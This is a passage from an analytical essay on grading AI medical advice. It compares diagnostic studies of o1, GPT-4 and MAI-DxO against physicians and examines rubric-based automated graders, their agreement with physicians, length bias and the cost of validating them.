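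Graders can overcome this if they have information the model lacked. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* describes a patient who came to a Boston hospital with a blood clot in the lungs, improved for a while and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. An AI model that had only the records identified the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, as a possible cause, and this turned out to be right. A doctor who would never have thought of lupus could still have marked that answer correct after reading how the case turned out.

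Treatment advice seldom comes with such an answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a two-centimetre lump that doctors find by chance in a patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may suit a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may suit one with a short life expectancy. Learning later that the lump was cancer doesn't show which plan was best for the patient. A grader who understands the choice less well than the model may therefore mark down the better plan.

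### Seventy-six emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models in six experiments. The most convincing one used real patients from the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), explains the procedure in more detail.

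The researchers picked patients at random from those the hospital admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care over two weeks. Two internists read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, separately wrote down the final diagnosis, and then settled their differences in person. Two other internists and two AI models, o1 and the older GPT-4o, listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit, using only the information recorded by then. Software put all the lists into the same style and cut each to five diagnoses. The first two internists then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

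They used the Bond scale, which runs from 0 to 5. A list scores 5 if it contains the exact diagnosis and 4 if it contains something very close. The table shows how often each list scored 4 or 5, with the number of patients in brackets.

| Information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage notes | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
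| Notes on admission to the ward | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

At triage, o1 gave a good list of possible diagnoses for at least nine patients for whom Physician 1 did not. A grader with that physician's judgement and only the triage notes could not have reliably told that o1 was right about them. The actual graders could tell because they knew what the patients turned out to have.

By the time patients were admitted, o1's lead over Physician 1 had shrunk to two patients, while the gap between the two physicians was seven. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two points. The experiment included only two physicians, so it can't show how o1 compares with doctors in general. Both were internists, and emergency physicians might have done better with triage notes.

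The graders often disagreed about how close a list came to the correct diagnosis, even though they had agreed on what that diagnosis was. They gave the same score to only 496 of the 911 lists that both had marked, or 54%. The kappa was 0.51, which almost certainly includes partial credit for near misses, because 54% exact agreement would otherwise produce a lower figure. Many of the disagreements may not have mattered, since a list counted as good whether it scored 4 or 5, and the graders settled their differences by discussion.

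Random mistakes by blind graders can't explain o1's lead. Suppose the graders accept a share s of the good lists and reject a share f of the bad ones, whoever wrote them. A contestant whose lists are good with probability t will then get a measured score of ts + (1 − t)(1 − f). Subtracting one contestant's score from another's gives:

measured gap = true gap × (s + f − 1)

If s and f are both 0.85, a true gap of 17 points will look like 12 on average. Random grading errors therefore tend to shrink the better contestant's apparent lead. The formula fails if graders make more mistakes in favour of one contestant, for example because that contestant writes longer answers.

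### Published cases and long lists

Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 143 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The cases come from a series in which a doctor reasons through a difficult case before the journal reveals the diagnosis. Two internists graded the model's lists of possible diagnoses and gave the same score in 84% of cases (kappa 0.66). The correct diagnosis came first on 52% of the lists and appeared somewhere on 78%.

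The difference between those figures shows how much a scoring rule can matter. In one case, the patient had an infection with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people can catch from handling fish or meat. The model ranked anthrax first and the correct infection third, yet its list scored 5 out of 5. That list might help a doctor by including a disease that is easy to overlook, but a doctor who acted only on the first suggestion would treat the patient for anthrax.

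The most detailed criticism of the paper is *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a blog post by allenlimd that also appeared as an online letter on *Science*'s website. allenlimd argues that several of the experiments rewarded listing many possibilities. For the published cases, the model's instructions didn't limit how many diagnoses it could list, and a correct diagnosis earned full marks anywhere on the list.

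This criticism applies less to the emergency patients, because the researchers capped every list at five. The letter says that o1 put the correct diagnosis "at the top" for 67% of them at triage, but that figure counts correct diagnoses anywhere on the list. Even with the cap, the lists may have differed in length, since a physician may have stopped at two or three. Long lists can't account for all of o1-preview's success on the published cases. On 101 cases that physicians had attempted in an earlier study, the model did better than the physicians even when only the first diagnosis counted.

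The model might also have seen some of these cases in training. It included the right diagnosis in 79.8% of cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, those percentages imply only about 34 later cases, too few to rule out a drop of 20 points.

The internists also graded the tests o1-preview would order next by comparing them with what the patient's own doctors had done. They judged 87.5% of the plans correct and only 1.5% unhelpful. They agreed with each other on 87% of cases, but kappa was 0.26 because most plans got the same mark. In one case described in the letter, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The plan earned one of the two available points, and the scoring did not consider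 that a patient would have good reason to object to the biopsy.

### What a known answer is worth

Microsoft tested its diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, on 304 cases from the same journal series. MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of physicians who choose questions and tests together. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes how Microsoft's researchers turned each case into a simulated consultation. A doctor or AI system begins with a short summary and must ask for every further finding, which a separate "gatekeeper" model then reveals.

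*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) gives the results of the first version, which had not been peer reviewed. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 85.5% of the cases, while 21 experienced physicians correctly diagnosed 20%. The physicians could not consult colleagues or reference materials, according to The AI Track's *Microsoft’s MAI-DxO Outperforms Doctors in Diagnosing Complex Cases*.

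*Science* published a peer-reviewed version in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO scored 83.2% and generalist physicians, who could now use reference materials, scored 36.1%. On 325 cases from a database of emergency admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

The system's score on the journal cases barely changed between the two versions, while the physicians' score rose by 16 points. Access to textbooks and the internet probably explains much of that rise. The physicians were still at a disadvantage, because in a real hospital such cases would normally go to a specialist, and a generalist could call one for help. The result is better evidence about generalists working alone than about what a hospital can do.

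*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a news report on the published study, doesn't name the graders or say how closely they agreed. That information matters less here than it would for treatment advice, because the journal had already published the diagnosis and graders only had to decide whether the AI's diagnosis referred to the same disease.

The generalists' 36% also roughly indicates how much knowing the answer helps a grader. Brodeur and colleagues' two internists graded diagnoses for cases from the same journal series and usually agreed, although a typical generalist would apparently solve only about a third of such cases alone. The comparison is loose because Microsoft's physicians had to request each finding. But it suggests that a hospital with confirmed diagnoses could use general internists to grade cases from many specialties. The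 hospital would need experts in rare diseases mainly to establish the diagnoses, which they often do anyway as part of patient care.

### Grading the reasoning behind a diagnosis

Some studies grade the reasoning as well as the diagnosis, because a correct diagnosis doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through up to six cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use ordinary reference tools. Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

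The 92% measures points earned for diagnostic reasoning, not the share of patients GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. The final diagnosis earned at most two points. Participants also earned points for plausible alternatives, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, and for the next steps they proposed. Two physicians from a trained group of three graded each answer without knowing which group it came from, and decided together which variations to accept. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66. So although the cases came from real patients with known diagnoses, much of the score depended on the graders' opinion of what counts as good reasoning.

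*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial's estimated difference of two points had a confidence interval from −4 to 8. That rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, so the trial didn't show that GPT-4 was useless to doctors.

Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same six cases to o1-preview, which had a median score of 97%. It scored an estimated 20 points higher than the physicians who had used only ordinary resources, but with just six answers from o1-preview, the difference could have been due to chance. Agreement between the two internists who graded those answers was also limited, with a kappa of only 0.42.

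Another experiment used 20 simulated patients from a course in clinical reasoning. Two internists graded the answers on a 10-point scale for how well the reasoning was written up. They gave o1-preview full marks on 78 of 80 answers and disagreed on only one (kappa 0.89). In an earlier study of the same cases, attending physicians had earned full marks on 28 of 80. But o1-preview didn't name significantly more of the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss than the physicians did. Although this second comparison included only 18 answers from the model, it suggests that a model can write up its reasoning far better than doctors without being much safer.

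### Management advice

Goh and colleagues' management trial used five cases chosen because the right course was unclear. For each case, a member of the research team, two generalists and two specialists in the relevant field revised a list of reasonable answers over several rounds, and each answer on the final list earned points. Ninety-two physicians then worked through the cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, while GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%.

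Goh and colleagues warn against reading a score of 40% as a pass or a fail. The lists covered everything that the panel thought reasonable, so a doctor who gives a short, sensible plan will miss most of the points.

Brodeur and colleagues gave the same five cases to o1-preview, which had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for the physicians who worked without GPT-4 in the earlier trial. This is the widest gap in the paper and the one the online letter criticises most. According to the letter, one question about a patient losing weight awarded 19 points across 22 possible steps. A scan of the abdomen earned one point, the same as asking whether the patient could afford food, and unnecessary tests lost no points.

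Suppose such a question lists 22 worthwhile steps, each worth one point. A doctor who orders the eight most important scores 8. A model that orders 40, of which 16 are on the list, scores 16. If the panel deducted half a point for each unlisted step, the model would score 4 and the doctor would still score 8. The ranking therefore depends on the penalty, which the panel set at zero. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that wrong answers lost no points and that physicians with GPT-4 may have scored higher just by writing more.

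Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 also tends to write long answers and its median was only 42%. A change of graders could explain some of it. Goh and colleagues' graders had practised together on two trial sets, whereas two other internists marked o1-preview's answers. The second pair agreed with each other (kappa 0.71), but that doesn't establish that they were as strict as the first team. The blog post's summary above the letter says that the earlier physicians had answered different cases, which is wrong for this experiment. Having the new graders mark a sample of the physicians' old answers could show how much of the gap came from the change.

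The grading panel's knowledge also limits what the score can measure. A model gets no points for proposing a better plan than any the panel thought of. If the panel members share a mistaken belief, the model gets points for repeating it. Applying the panel's scoring list may take less expertise than writing it, but no patient's later test results will correct the list.

### Ratings near the maximum

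*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) relied even more heavily on the graders' opinions. Kenyan nurses wrote short descriptions of situations they faced at work, and doctors and five AI models answered 507 of them. Most of the doctors had less than a year's experience. Six family physicians, working in pairs, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told who had written it.

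The doctors averaged 2.76 for accuracy and expert knowledge, while the models averaged 4.25 to 4.73. For including all the critical information, the doctors averaged 2.58 and the models 4.16 to 4.68. Every model had an estimated chance above 90% of scoring at least 4 on every quality. The margins of error for the five models mostly overlapped, although OpenAI's o3 usually had the highest average.

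Paired raters agreed poorly. Depending on the model and the quality being rated, weighted kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models' answers and from 0.07 to 0.55 for the doctors'. Kappa tends to be low when almost every answer gets a 4 or 5, so these figures don't prove that the raters were careless. But ratings clustered at the top of the scale are weak evidence of which model is better. The models may have been almost equally good at these questions, or the raters may have been unable to see where they differed. Mwaniki and colleagues could test the raters by planting serious errors in some answers and checking whether the ratings fell.

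The doctors' much lower ratings are harder to dismiss as noise, but the doctors and the models had different tasks. The doctors wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse, and their typical answer was 100 words. The researchers told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, and the models' typical answers ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. A short answer to an experienced nurse may leave out steps the nurse already knows, and a rater looking for missing information will mark it down.

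The raters hardly penalised length. They gave the doctors 4.28 for avoiding unnecessary information and the models between 4.25 and 4.35, even though one model's answers were ten times as long as the doctors'. The extra words may have been useful, but a nurse treating a sick child might have rated the answers differently.

### Does a confirmed diagnosis make grading better?

If a confirmed diagnosis makes grading more accurate, one might expect graders who have one to agree more. The table compares the studies.

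| Study and task | Who graded | Reference standard | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency patients | Two internists, blind to the source | Final diagnosis, which the same two had set from the full record | 54%, kappa 0.51 |
| Brodeur and colleagues, published cases | Two internists | Diagnosis published by the journal | 84%, kappa 0.66 |
| Brodeur and colleagues, next tests | Two internists | What the patient's doctors did | 87%, kappa 0.26 |
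| Brodeur and colleagues, written reasoning | Two internists | 10-point scale for written reasoning | 99%, kappa 0.89 |
| Brodeur and colleagues, six diagnostic cases | Two internists | Goh and colleagues' points for diagnosis and reasoning | Kappa 0.42 |
| Brodeur and colleagues, management | Two internists | Expert panel's list of reasonable answers | Kappa 0.71 |
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | Two of three physicians, blind to the group | Points for diagnosis and reasoning, with variations the graders accepted | Kappa 0.66 |
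| Goh and colleagues, management | Two of three physicians, blind to the group | Expert panel's list of reasonable answers | 82%, kappa 0.80 |
| Mwaniki and colleagues, advice to nurses | Pairs drawn from six family physicians, blind to the source | Raters' own judgement of 11 qualities | Kappa −0.10 to 0.55 |

Agreement between graders doesn't follow that pattern, since it was higher on management advice (kappa 0.80) than on the emergency patients' diagnoses (0.51). The studies calculated agreement in different ways, so small differences mean little, but this one probably reflects how precise the marking instructions were. Two graders can easily agree on whether an answer mentions asking about food, but they may disagree on whether "heart failure" is very close to inflamed heart muscle, even when both know that is the correct diagnosis.

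High agreement on management therefore shows that the panel wrote a clear list, but it doesn't show that the list was right. The cardiovascular study was an intermediate case, because a guideline and a formula determined the correct risk category. Its cardiologists could agree almost completely, but the accuracy of their grades depended on the guideline.

None of these studies directly tested how much a confirmed diagnosis helps graders. In such a test, physicians would grade the same answers twice, first from the information the model had and then after learning the final diagnosis. If the marks changed a lot, and changed most on the answers where the model beat the physicians, the value of a confirmed diagnosis would be clear. The emergency experiment comes closest, because the graders and the physicians they graded had the same specialty and differed mainly in how much of the record they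 had seen.

### When the diagnosis is uncertain or missing

In the emergency experiment, the "final diagnosis" was itself a judgement by two physicians who had read the record. Such a judgement is hardly open to doubt for a broken hip, but two good doctors could read the same notes on a frail patient with a fever, confusion and failing kidneys and name different causes. Knowing how the illness progressed would help them, but it might not establish the cause. David Reich, a hospital executive in New York who was not involved in the study, told KIOS that outcomes in real medicine are "much more subtle" than a tricky final diagnosis.

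The record also depends on what the treating doctors thought to test for. Suppose 100 patients have lupus, and their doctors suspect, test for and confirm it in 60. The other 40 go home with another diagnosis. A model names lupus in 90 of the 100, 54 of them confirmed cases and 36 missed ones. A grader relying on the records will credit the 54 and mark the other 36 wrong, although those are also correct. A second model that missed the same 40 patients would lose no marks. The better a model is at finding what doctors overlook, the more this kind of reference standard will underrate it.

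Patients with a usable diagnosis are also an unusual group. Brodeur and colleagues sampled only admitted patients, so they left out everyone a doctor had sent home, including people with a serious illness the doctor had missed. Those are some of the patients who might benefit most from a second opinion. The *New England Journal of Medicine* cases are biased the other way, toward difficult cases, though these usually end with a definite answer. Good scores on either group may not carry over to a clinic where many patients get better before anyone finds out what was wrong.

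For some patients, the right answer is a probability. If a doctor estimates a patient's chance of heart disease at 10% and the patient turns out to have it, the estimate may still have been sound. Brodeur and colleagues' remaining experiment therefore compared estimates on five cases with figures that an expert panel had drawn from published research. No physician had to grade the answers, since the researchers could measure the difference between each estimate and the panel's figure. In general, o1-preview performed about as well as GPT-4, and the estimates of 553 practitioners varied far more than either model's. This method works only for questions that can be answered with data from earlier patients, so it can't be used to check whether a model has correctly recognised that a particular patient is unusual.

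### Letting patients' outcomes do the grading

A trial that follows patients can evaluate management advice without asking an expert which plan is better. Researchers randomly assign patients to doctors with or without the AI system, then compare deaths, complications or time in hospital. One patient's outcome is weak evidence, because a patient who recovers might have recovered under any plan, but the average difference between large groups measures the effect of the advice.

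Such trials need many patients. If a system reduced deaths from 10% to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. They would need more if they randomised whole clinics instead of individuals. A trial of that size takes years, and developers may have replaced the model by the time it ends.

Researchers have started testing AI with practising doctors, though many of the trials measure decisions instead of patients' health. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes ALLIANCE, a trial in which 82 physicians at seven hospitals diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases. A certified AI tool did not improve accuracy more than ordinary search tools did. The share of correct first diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI tool and from 23.3% to 35.0% with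 search. The doctors with the AI tool took 94 seconds per case instead of 206. They also rated their support more highly, so their ratings were a poor guide to the tool's effect on accuracy.

More encouragingly, Mwaniki and colleagues cite randomised studies in routine care in which clinicians made measurably better decisions with an AI system built into their work. Microsoft's researchers plan to test their orchestrator next on emergency department triage at Beth Israel Deaconess. Better decisions should lead to healthier patients, but judging which decisions are better again depends on a guideline or an expert's opinion. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist at the University of Edinburgh, argues in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that studies still need to show whether these tools reduce harm and avoid unnecessary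 tests.

Even a successful outcome trial would grade only the system as a whole. It could show that patients do better on average when doctors follow the model's advice, including advice no expert would have thought to give, but not whether a doctor should follow the advice for the next patient with a lump in the lung.

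## Rubrics and automated graders

Outcome trials are too slow for developers who need thousands of grades quickly, so many use rubrics and automated graders instead. The fourth premise of the scarcity argument is that no such tool can help grade more answers with the same amount of expert time without losing accuracy.

### How a rubric produces a score

Suppose someone with a cold asks a chatbot whether to take antibiotics left over from an earlier illness. A physician writes four criteria for grading the answer and assigns points to each. The first criterion in the table comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, and the other three are made up.

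| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | +7 | Met | Met |
| Lists symptoms that call for a doctor | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests ways to relieve the cold | +3 | Met | Met |
| Advises taking the leftover antibiotics if the cold lasts a week | −8 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 10/15 = 67% | 7/15 = 47% |

The automated grader reads the question and the answer, then marks each criterion "met" or "not met". The score is the points earned divided by the points a perfect answer would earn. The physician has already decided what good advice contains and how much each part matters, so the grader mainly has to recognise whether the answer includes those parts.

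The physician writes the criteria once, and the grader can apply them to any number of answers. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) applied these criteria to Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the search results, though the physicians had not written them for that use. They collected the overviews in September 2026 by sending Google 3,611 of the HealthBench questions.

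The study's coders had no clinical expertise, so the study used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade the summaries against 41,180 criteria. A physician spending one minute on each criterion would have needed about 690 hours, costing roughly $103,000 at $150 an hour. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall, 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. When the physicians had listed a specific false or harmful claim to watch for, 22.2% of the summaries made it.

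### The hours that go into writing

ClinConsensus, a Chinese test by Alibaba researchers, shows how much expert work a rubric can take. It has 2,500 cases, each with 30 equally weighted criteria. Zheng and colleagues report that a physician took about eight hours to write an easy case, 12 for a medium one and 16 for a hard one, and that another physician spent two to four hours reviewing each case. For the whole test, that comes to 35,000 to 40,000 hours.

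They put the total cost at around 1.6 million yuan (roughly $230,000), which works out at about $6 an hour. Either the physicians earned very little or the estimate of their hours is too high. At $150 an hour, the same work would have cost more than $5 million.

A rubric saves expert time only if it is used to grade enough answers. In the 10 to 20 hours that one case took, a physician who spent 15 minutes per answer could have graded 40 to 80 answers directly, and the study tested only 11 models. This comparison somewhat overstates the time a rubric takes, because the hours also cover writing the case and a reference answer, and any test needs cases. Still, a rubric saves the most time when a developer uses the same question many times, as in training. Spread over 10,000 answers, 20 hours of writing comes to about seven seconds per answer.

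Some criteria can be graded without a physician. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistants on real hospital records. Eight trained annotators checked and corrected the rubrics for 1,296 exchanges, and a physician helped them judge whether the conversations were realistic. Anyone who can read the record can check whether an answer gives the patient's latest potassium level, but deciding whether that level is dangerous for this patient takes more training.

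### How closely graders match physicians

Studies of automated graders often report macro-F1, which measures how well two sets of "met" and "not met" marks match. For each of the two marks:

F1 = 2 × (times both graders gave the mark) / (times one gave it + times the other gave it)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so it gives little credit for always choosing the more common mark. If a physician marks 80 of 100 criteria "not met", a grader that marks them all "not met" agrees with the physician 80% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

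Med Evidence Bench is a third medical test that offers this comparison, along with HealthBench and ClinConsensus. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. It includes 365 scenarios built from real laboratory reports. Its scoring is stricter than HealthBench's because an answer that makes any of the listed dangerous errors gets no points. Answer B about the antibiotics could therefore score zero.

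| Test | Automated grader | Grader's match with physicians | Physicians' match with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, repeated by Agnoli and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| ClinConsensus | GPT-5.1 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| ClinConsensus | Small Qwen model trained on physicians' marks | 0.826 | 0.772 |
| Med Evidence Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 0.930 | 0.904 |

In all three tests, the automated grader matched physicians about as well as physicians matched each other. But Med Evidence Bench's 0.930 doesn't mean that its grader is better than HealthBench's, because the tests set different tasks. HealthBench compares its grader with the judgements of individual physicians, including their slips. Med Evidence Bench uses the majority view of three physicians, which removes many slips, as it did for the German panel. Each of its criteria also describes a single behaviour, which should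 make it easier to mark.

Agreement between graders also depends on the answers being graded. In ClinConsensus, two groups of physicians marked the same 82,500 criteria, on answers from 11 models to 250 cases. The macro-F1 between the two groups was 0.84 for one model's answers and 0.71 for another's. Agreement tended to be low when an answer was broadly sensible but left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital. Med Evidence Bench checked its grader on 1,296 criteria, all applied to one model's answers, so the result could differ for a model that writes less explicitly.

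The trained grader in ClinConsensus learned from physicians' marks on answers from 12 models, and the researchers tested it on answers from 11 others. Both sets of answers seem to come from the same 250 cases. If so, the test shows that the grader works on answers from new models, but not whether it can apply new criteria.

Med Evidence Bench scored the grader and the physicians against different reference standards. The grader had to match the majority of three physicians, while each physician had to match the other two, with a fourth deciding whenever those two disagreed. When the three split two to one, the physician in the minority was therefore always counted wrong, and the other two were counted right only if the fourth agreed with them. The physicians could average at most two-thirds on these criteria, while the grader could get every one right. On unanimous criteria, the physicians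 had the advantage, since only the grader could be counted wrong. A fairer test would score an additional physician on every criterion against the same three-physician majority.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues report that the automated grader did best on calculations, at 0.968, and worst on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly to the patient, at 0.848. Physicians averaged 0.801 on the harder criteria about finding and applying evidence, where they often disagreed. The researchers warn against treating the grader's higher figures on these criteria as an advantage, and recommend automated grading as an approximation of physicians' judgement, not a replacement for it.

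### Biology and the limits of cheap grading

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, tested automated graders outside medicine. It compared five methods on essays, attempts to get harmful replies from models, and two sets of biology tasks, all of which experts had graded. The simplest method, giving the model one complete rubric and asking for a score, performed best. It reduced average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline automated graders.

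Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did worse, which seems to conflict with the medical tests. This may be because physicians wrote the medical criteria separately from the start, whereas RAND's method broke up an existing rubric. Some qualities of an essay, such as whether the argument holds together, are hard to judge one piece at a time.

RAND's best automated grader did as well as human graders for less than a thousandth of the time and money. But the human graders were non-experts in a small pilot, and non-experts often miss errors in specialist answers even with help. Dev and colleagues advise developers to check their graders against domain experts before using them. In an earlier RAND report, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), Persaud, Lee and colleagues also concluded that their biology grader needed a more rigorous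 test of accuracy. One difficulty was the order of steps in laboratory instructions. A rubric could give full marks to an answer that includes every step but puts two in an order that ruins the experiment.

### Which answers graders favour

A language model may grade its own answers too generously, as most of the models tested for this in the German flashcard study did. Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, found a wider bias in favour of machine-written text. They compared replies from the care team and from a bot based on GPT-4 to 157 messages from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group.

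Clinicians who didn't know the source of each reply rated the care team higher for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the bot higher only for empathy. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 used the same rubric and rated the bot higher on all four qualities. Bias toward their own model family can't explain this, because the bot used GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Hao and colleagues suggest that the graders responded to the polished, structured style that language models share. These are old models, and style can affect a score for a broad quality such as "clarity" more than a score for a specific criterion about antibiotics. Still, a grader with this bias could score a fluent but incorrect reply above a doctor's blunt but correct one.

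Other evidence of favouritism is weaker than it looks. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) had models and three specialists rate answers about complex lymphatic anomalies from 1 to 5. Google's Gemma 3 rated answers from its predecessor, Gemma 2, 0.85 points higher than the specialists did, and answers from Meta's Llama 3.2 0.83 points higher, so it was probably lenient in general rather than favouring Gemma 2.

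A grader can also be too strict. GPT-5.1 marked 37% of the ClinConsensus criteria as "met", while the two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54%. A hospital measuring how much of the necessary advice a model gives would get a much lower figure from GPT-5.1 than from its own doctors. Strictness matters less for ranking models if it affects them all equally. When Zheng and colleagues used the trained grader instead, four of the top five models stayed in the top five, but only two of the top three stayed in the top three.

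The rubric itself can favour long answers, as the scoring lists in the management trials did. Zhao, Yang and colleagues asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and found that scores rose by about six percentage points for every 1,000 extra characters. Some of the extra text was presumably useful. But physicians who answered 285 ClinConsensus cases met only 34% of the criteria, as judged by other physicians. The 11 models averaged between 40% and 52% on the whole test, even with the stricter grader. The physicians may have left out advice they thought obvious or unnecessary, so their low score doesn't show that they knew less.

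### When the physicians are wrong

A more basic weakness of the comparisons with physicians is that, as in the management trials, agreement about which criteria an answer meets doesn't show that the criteria are medically sound. Even a macro-F1 of 0.930 is evidence only that the grader applies the criteria much as physicians do.

Choosing an automated grader by its agreement with physicians' majority marks can favour the worse of two graders. If those marks are wrong on 50 of 1,000 criteria, a grader that copies every mark has 100% agreement but is right only 95% of the time. A grader that is always right has only 95% agreement, so it would rank lower.

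A rubric also omits whatever its author didn't know. One ClinConsensus case concerned a cancer patient on immunotherapy whose lungs had become inflamed, possibly because of the treatment. All 11 models left out the same specialist tests and steps for managing the drug's side effects. They lost marks for this only because the rubric's author knew that a good answer should include them. Similarly, the 22.2% figure for Google's summaries counts only the harmful claims that physicians had thought to list.

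The best reply to this objection is that a criterion can rest on a document rather than on its author's opinion. In Med Evidence Bench, physicians linked each criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a particular version of a guideline, textbook or similar document. They also checked that the passage applied to the patient in the scenario. Someone who doubts a criterion can read the passage instead of asking for another opinion.

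This also makes mistakes easier to correct. Suppose a new guideline lowers the blood-test result at which doctors should refer a patient with liver disease. The researchers can find every criterion that relies on the old threshold, have a physician revise it, and rerun the grader on all the stored answers. With human graders, somebody would have to regrade the affected answers by hand. Zhao, Yang and colleagues designed the links partly for this purpose, but they haven't yet tested the process on successive versions of a guideline.

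Linking criteria to published evidence can't help when the guideline is wrong or when there is no good evidence, as with many contested items. It can also make a score depend on which guideline the authors chose. Med Evidence Bench relies mostly on Chinese sources, so an answer based on equivalent international advice might lose points. Many criteria also required the answer to name its source, although the question didn't ask for one. The models scored only 18% to 45% on the laboratory reports, but some of the lost points came from answers that reached the right conclusion without citing a guideline.

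### The cost of checking a grader

Experts must also check the grader itself. The number of marks they need depends on how precise the result has to be. If the true agreement is about 90% and the researchers want to estimate it to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, they need:

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 385

At one minute per mark, this takes one expert about six and a half hours and costs less than $1,000 at $150 an hour. That is feasible even in a specialty with a few hundred members. Repeating the check in each of ClinConsensus's 36 specialties would take 13,860 marks and cost about $35,000. Doing all of this separately for each of the 11 models would cost about $380,000, still far less than writing the test would have cost at the same hourly rate.

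The formula assumes the marks are independent. With 30 criteria per answer, 385 marks could come from only 13 answers, and a single misreading of an answer may make several of its marks wrong. The usual correction is to multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of criteria per answer and r is the correlation between errors on the same answer. If r is just 0.05, the multiplier is 2.45 and the check needs about 940 marks. Sampling a few criteria from each of many answers is better, although the expert then has more to read.

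An overall figure can also hide the errors that matter most. If 5% of the criteria concern dangerous advice, a sample of 385 will include only about 19 of them, too few to reliably tell a grader that misses one in ten from one that misses one in four. A hospital would need a separate, larger sample of those criteria.

Even if a grader agrees with physicians on 90% of criteria, 69% of answers with 11 criteria will have at least one mark that a physician would dispute, assuming errors are independent (1 − 0.9¹¹). Random errors largely average out over thousands of answers, so the grader can still show which of two models is better, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether a patient should trust a particular answer.

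### Questions without a rubric

The fourth premise is therefore too strong for tests that reuse their questions. For those tests, automated graders can apply physicians' rubrics to many more answers, and they agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. But a patient's question to a chatbot is usually new, and no physician will spend ten hours writing a rubric for it. A model could supply the standard instead, and the rare-disease study used a version of this approach.

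Zhao, Oh and colleagues wanted a reference answer for each of 25 questions, but having specialists write them would have taken too long. Three specialists had already rated answers from seven models and rated GPT-4's highest, averaging 4.77 out of 5, so the researchers used GPT-4's answers as the reference for grading the other six models. This still took specialists' time, because only their ratings showed that GPT-4's answers were good enough. Also, if one of those answers contained a mistake, a model that got the point right would be marked down.

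With these references, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the specialists' and cost less than one cent per answer. Without them, the correlation was at most 0.69. Removing the references lowered a small DeepSeek model's correlation from 0.51 to 0.18. Even with the references, GPT-4 did less well at separating good answers from poor ones. Its correlation on that task was 0.51, which would mean agreeing with the specialists on about three answers in four if half the answers were good.

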